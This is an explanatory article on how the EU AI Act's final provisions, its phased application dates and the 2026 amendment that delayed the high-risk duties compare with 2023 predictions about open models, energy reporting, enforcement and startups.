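Macron's warning had some force because the Council still had to vote. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, but blocking a law takes at least four member states. Verfassungsblog (2024) described fears that the three governments might still block the Act. On 2 February 2024, the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the final compromise text.

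## How the predictions compare with the law that took effect

The duties in the final AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, start on different dates between February 2025 and August 2028. By December 2026, the bans and the duties for general-purpose models applied, but the strict rules for high-risk systems did not. Only some of the predictions from 2023 can therefore be settled so far.

### When the rules apply

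The dates below come from the implementation timeline of the European Parliament and, for older models, the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Date | What begins to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; penalties for other breaches, but no fines yet for model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; the Commission's power to enforce the model duties, including through fines |
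| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

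### The 2026 delay

The last two dates come from an amendment to the law. The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). According to the law firm Garrigues, it was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

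The main reason was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or data quality means. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, according to the European Parliament, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

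Critics of the law can cite recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in which the legislators conceded that the delays had led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the law overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo also called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that the EU had only given itself more time.

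Defenders can point to the same recital, because it attributes the delay to late standards and late national authorities rather than to the duties themselves. Most of those duties survived, and the amendment added a ban. But defenders still have to explain why the EU set a deadline that depended on documents nobody had written. The delay is good evidence of poor planning but much weaker evidence that the high-risk duties are too heavy, since no company has yet had to meet them.

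The amendment made some duties lighter. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which the original law allowed only for the smallest. Companies must help their staff understand AI but no longer have to ensure a particular level of understanding. According to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council announcement on the site of the EU's diplomatic service, the amendment also gave national authorities until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes. Startups therefore have to wait longer for some of the promised help.

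The law also has a substantial loophole for existing products. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after that date without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies with nearly finished products a good reason to launch them before the deadline.

### Did open models need licences?

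The final law requires no official permission to release a general-purpose model, open or closed, and its duties for such models do not fall on the site that hosts them. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is its provider. When a consortium releases a model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, which partly answers the worry that nobody in an informal project would know who was responsible.

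The open-source exemption also frees developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how the model is used. The European Commission adds that the licence must allow use "without monetisation", so a company that publishes its weights but charges for the model may lose the exemption.

Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but only for general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training the largest Llama 2 model took about eight times that many operations.

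The rules turned out to be light for people who adapt other developers' models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a startup that fine-tunes a model counts as a model provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested threshold is one third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model of Llama 2's size, trained on 2 trillion tokens, a startup would have to train it on about 670 billion more. A company retraining a model on its customer emails would fall far short of that, and even a startup that reached the threshold would only have to document its own changes.

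The guidelines do not bind courts, and they do not fully settle whether the duties cover free uploads by non-profit groups. They list uploading a model for direct download as a way of placing it on the market, but the law's definition still requires "a commercial activity".

By July 2025 the worry about open models had changed. In a Hacker News thread that month, one user wrote that the rules required developers to track outputs, which is impossible once other people have downloaded the weights, and asked whether this amounted to a ban. The best reply was that whoever builds a product on the model takes over the tracking, as with any open-source library. That is correct for high-risk systems, whose own providers and deployers must handle the logs. It is less accurate for open models with systemic risk, because their developers must track and report serious incidents and may never hear of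 them.

### Was energy reporting dropped?

Another prediction from June 2023, that energy reporting would not survive the negotiations, was largely correct for high-risk systems. The Parliament had wanted these systems to be able to record their energy use, but the final law does not require this. It relies instead on future standards for reducing consumption. The standards bodies have not delivered them, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

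For general-purpose models, the prediction was wrong. Providers must record a model's "known or estimated energy consumption", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* shows, and may estimate it from the amount of computation if they have no measurement. Suppose a model took 8.4 × 10^23 operations to train, on chips that each managed 1.4 × 10^14 operations a second and drew 400 watts:

(8.4 × 10^23) ÷ (1.4 × 10^14) = 6 × 10^9 chip-seconds

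6 × 10^9 seconds × 400 watts = 2.4 × 10^12 joules, or about 670 megawatt-hours

This estimate leaves out cooling and failed training runs, and it would double if the chips worked at half that speed for the same power. Two companies could therefore report very different figures for similar models. But the estimate helps projects that train on borrowed supercomputers and cannot measure their energy consumption.

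The public will see little of this information because it goes into the technical documentation, which most open models do not need. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the Commission may set a common measurement method. It was still working on one in 2026, when it consulted on how to measure energy during training and use. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reported that the work could also lead to an energy and emissions label.

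### Did the law cover all software?

When the first bans took effect in February 2025, Hacker News users again argued over whether the EU was regulating dangerous uses or software in general. One user objected that ordinary software and old statistical methods could do everything on the list of banned practices. The best reply, from btown, quoted recital 12 of the final law, which excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons".

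If a bank's software refuses loans to everyone below a fixed income, it follows a rule that a person wrote, so it is not an AI system. If the bank trains software on past defaults to predict who is likely to repay, that software is an AI system, and scoring people's credit is a high-risk use. Other users worried that a thermostat might count as AI. A thermostat that learns its owner's habits probably does, but the law would impose almost no requirements on it unless it controlled something dangerous, such as an incubator.

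One user, johndhi, asked why the technology should matter if a use is bad enough to ban. A handwritten rule can discriminate as badly as a trained model. Others in the thread usually answered that a regulator can read a handwritten rule and ask who wrote it. That is a better reason to require extra documentation for AI than to ban a practice only when it involves AI, although other laws, such as those on discrimination and privacy, still apply to software that uses handwritten rules.

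The ban that began in December 2026 applies to products designed to undress people in photos. It also applies to image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to do so, if their providers have not put reasonable safeguards in place. The European Union wrote in recital 12 of the amendment that the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical abilities. It also said that what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source.

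### Did developers keep their models out of Europe?

Some companies did withhold or delay AI products in the EU, at least for a while, but the AI Act was rarely the only reason. In 2024 Meta did not license its image-processing Llama 3.2 models to developers based in the EU. Its main dispute with European regulators was about training on users' posts, which the GDPR governs. OpenAI's improved voice feature for ChatGPT also reached the EU late, and in October 2024 a Hacker News user complained of being months behind American developers. None of the AI Act's duties applied at the time. Companies may have been cautious about the coming rules, but it is hard to separate that caution from their privacy problems.

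Under the Commission's guidelines, a startup in Lisbon that builds an American model into a product for Europeans becomes the model's provider if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU. The startup would then need to summarise training data that it has probably never seen. A large American company's withdrawal would therefore most affect the Europeans building on its models.

Providers had less reason to build a separate model for Europe because most of their duties consist of documentation, although the copyright rules could affect what they train on. They can also refuse the voluntary code of practice without withdrawing from Europe, since the law lets them show compliance by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, as PPC Land (2025) reported.

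### Strict rules and weak enforcement

A more cynical prediction was that Europe would write rules heavy enough to scare companies away and then fail to enforce them. It is too early to judge the prediction about enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026. For the year before that, its AI Office had promised to work with companies that had signed the code rather than punish them for incomplete compliance. The high-risk rules do not apply yet.

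National authorities were set up late, which supports the cynics. Recital 29 of the amendment may also support them, because in it the legislators thought it necessary to tell the Commission to give the AI Office enough staff and money.

But the amendment strengthened that office. It will supervise most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, or belongs to the same corporate group, and it can investigate and fine those providers itself. If a national authority asks it to act, it must say within four months whether it will. Under the GDPR, cases against large technology companies often depended on the regulator in a single country. The amendment should avoid that problem, but only if the office has enough staff to use these powers.

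### Did the law hurt European startups?

The best-known version of the startup argument on Hacker News in October 2024 came up in a discussion of an article that listed the procedures a startup would face before selling an AI tutor in Europe. A commenter predicted that either only the biggest companies, mostly American, could compete, or startups would build their products elsewhere and deal with the EU later.

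The best reply was that parents need security and records they can check because children trust a tutor, and that common rules stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. The article also exaggerated the procedure by including approval by an outside body, which only the biometric systems in Annex III may need. A tutor that marks students' work in a school would be high-risk, but one that only explains fractions probably would not be.

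Neither side had much evidence on cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. For a startup with one such product and a turnover of €2 million, that is 1.2% to 2% of revenue. At a turnover of €200,000 it is 12% to 20%, which could decide whether the product is worth launching. At €500 million it is less than 0.01%. The estimate is a forecast, and a startup may lose more from a six-month delay to a sale than from the paperwork.

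Funding news does not settle whether the law harmed European AI companies. Mistral, whose survival the law had supposedly threatened, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, but one company's success is little evidence of whether the law kept others from being founded. The large gap between American and European investment does not prove that the law did damage either, because it existed long before the law. American startups have more venture capital and a bigger single market. European companies often pay more for electricity, which matters a great deal for training models but very little for a startup that rents access to one over the internet.

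A fair test would compare European startups that the law affects to different degrees, then make the same comparison in the United States, where the law has much less influence. Hiring software is high-risk and coding assistants usually are not, but European makers of both face similar investors and the same fragmented market. Suppose that EU funding fell by 20% for hiring startups and 15% for coding startups, while US funding rose by 5% for hiring startups and 10% for coding startups. The gap would be five points in both places, probably because investors everywhere preferred coding tools.

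The comparison would be imperfect because American companies that sell hiring software in Europe must follow the law too. Researchers could check it by looking at what happened once a delay to the high-risk rules became likely in late 2025. If those rules were holding back investment, funding for European hiring and credit startups should then have risen relative to funding for other AI startups. A rush of launches just before December 2027 would also suggest that companies find the duties costly, though they might only be responding to the rules on existing products.
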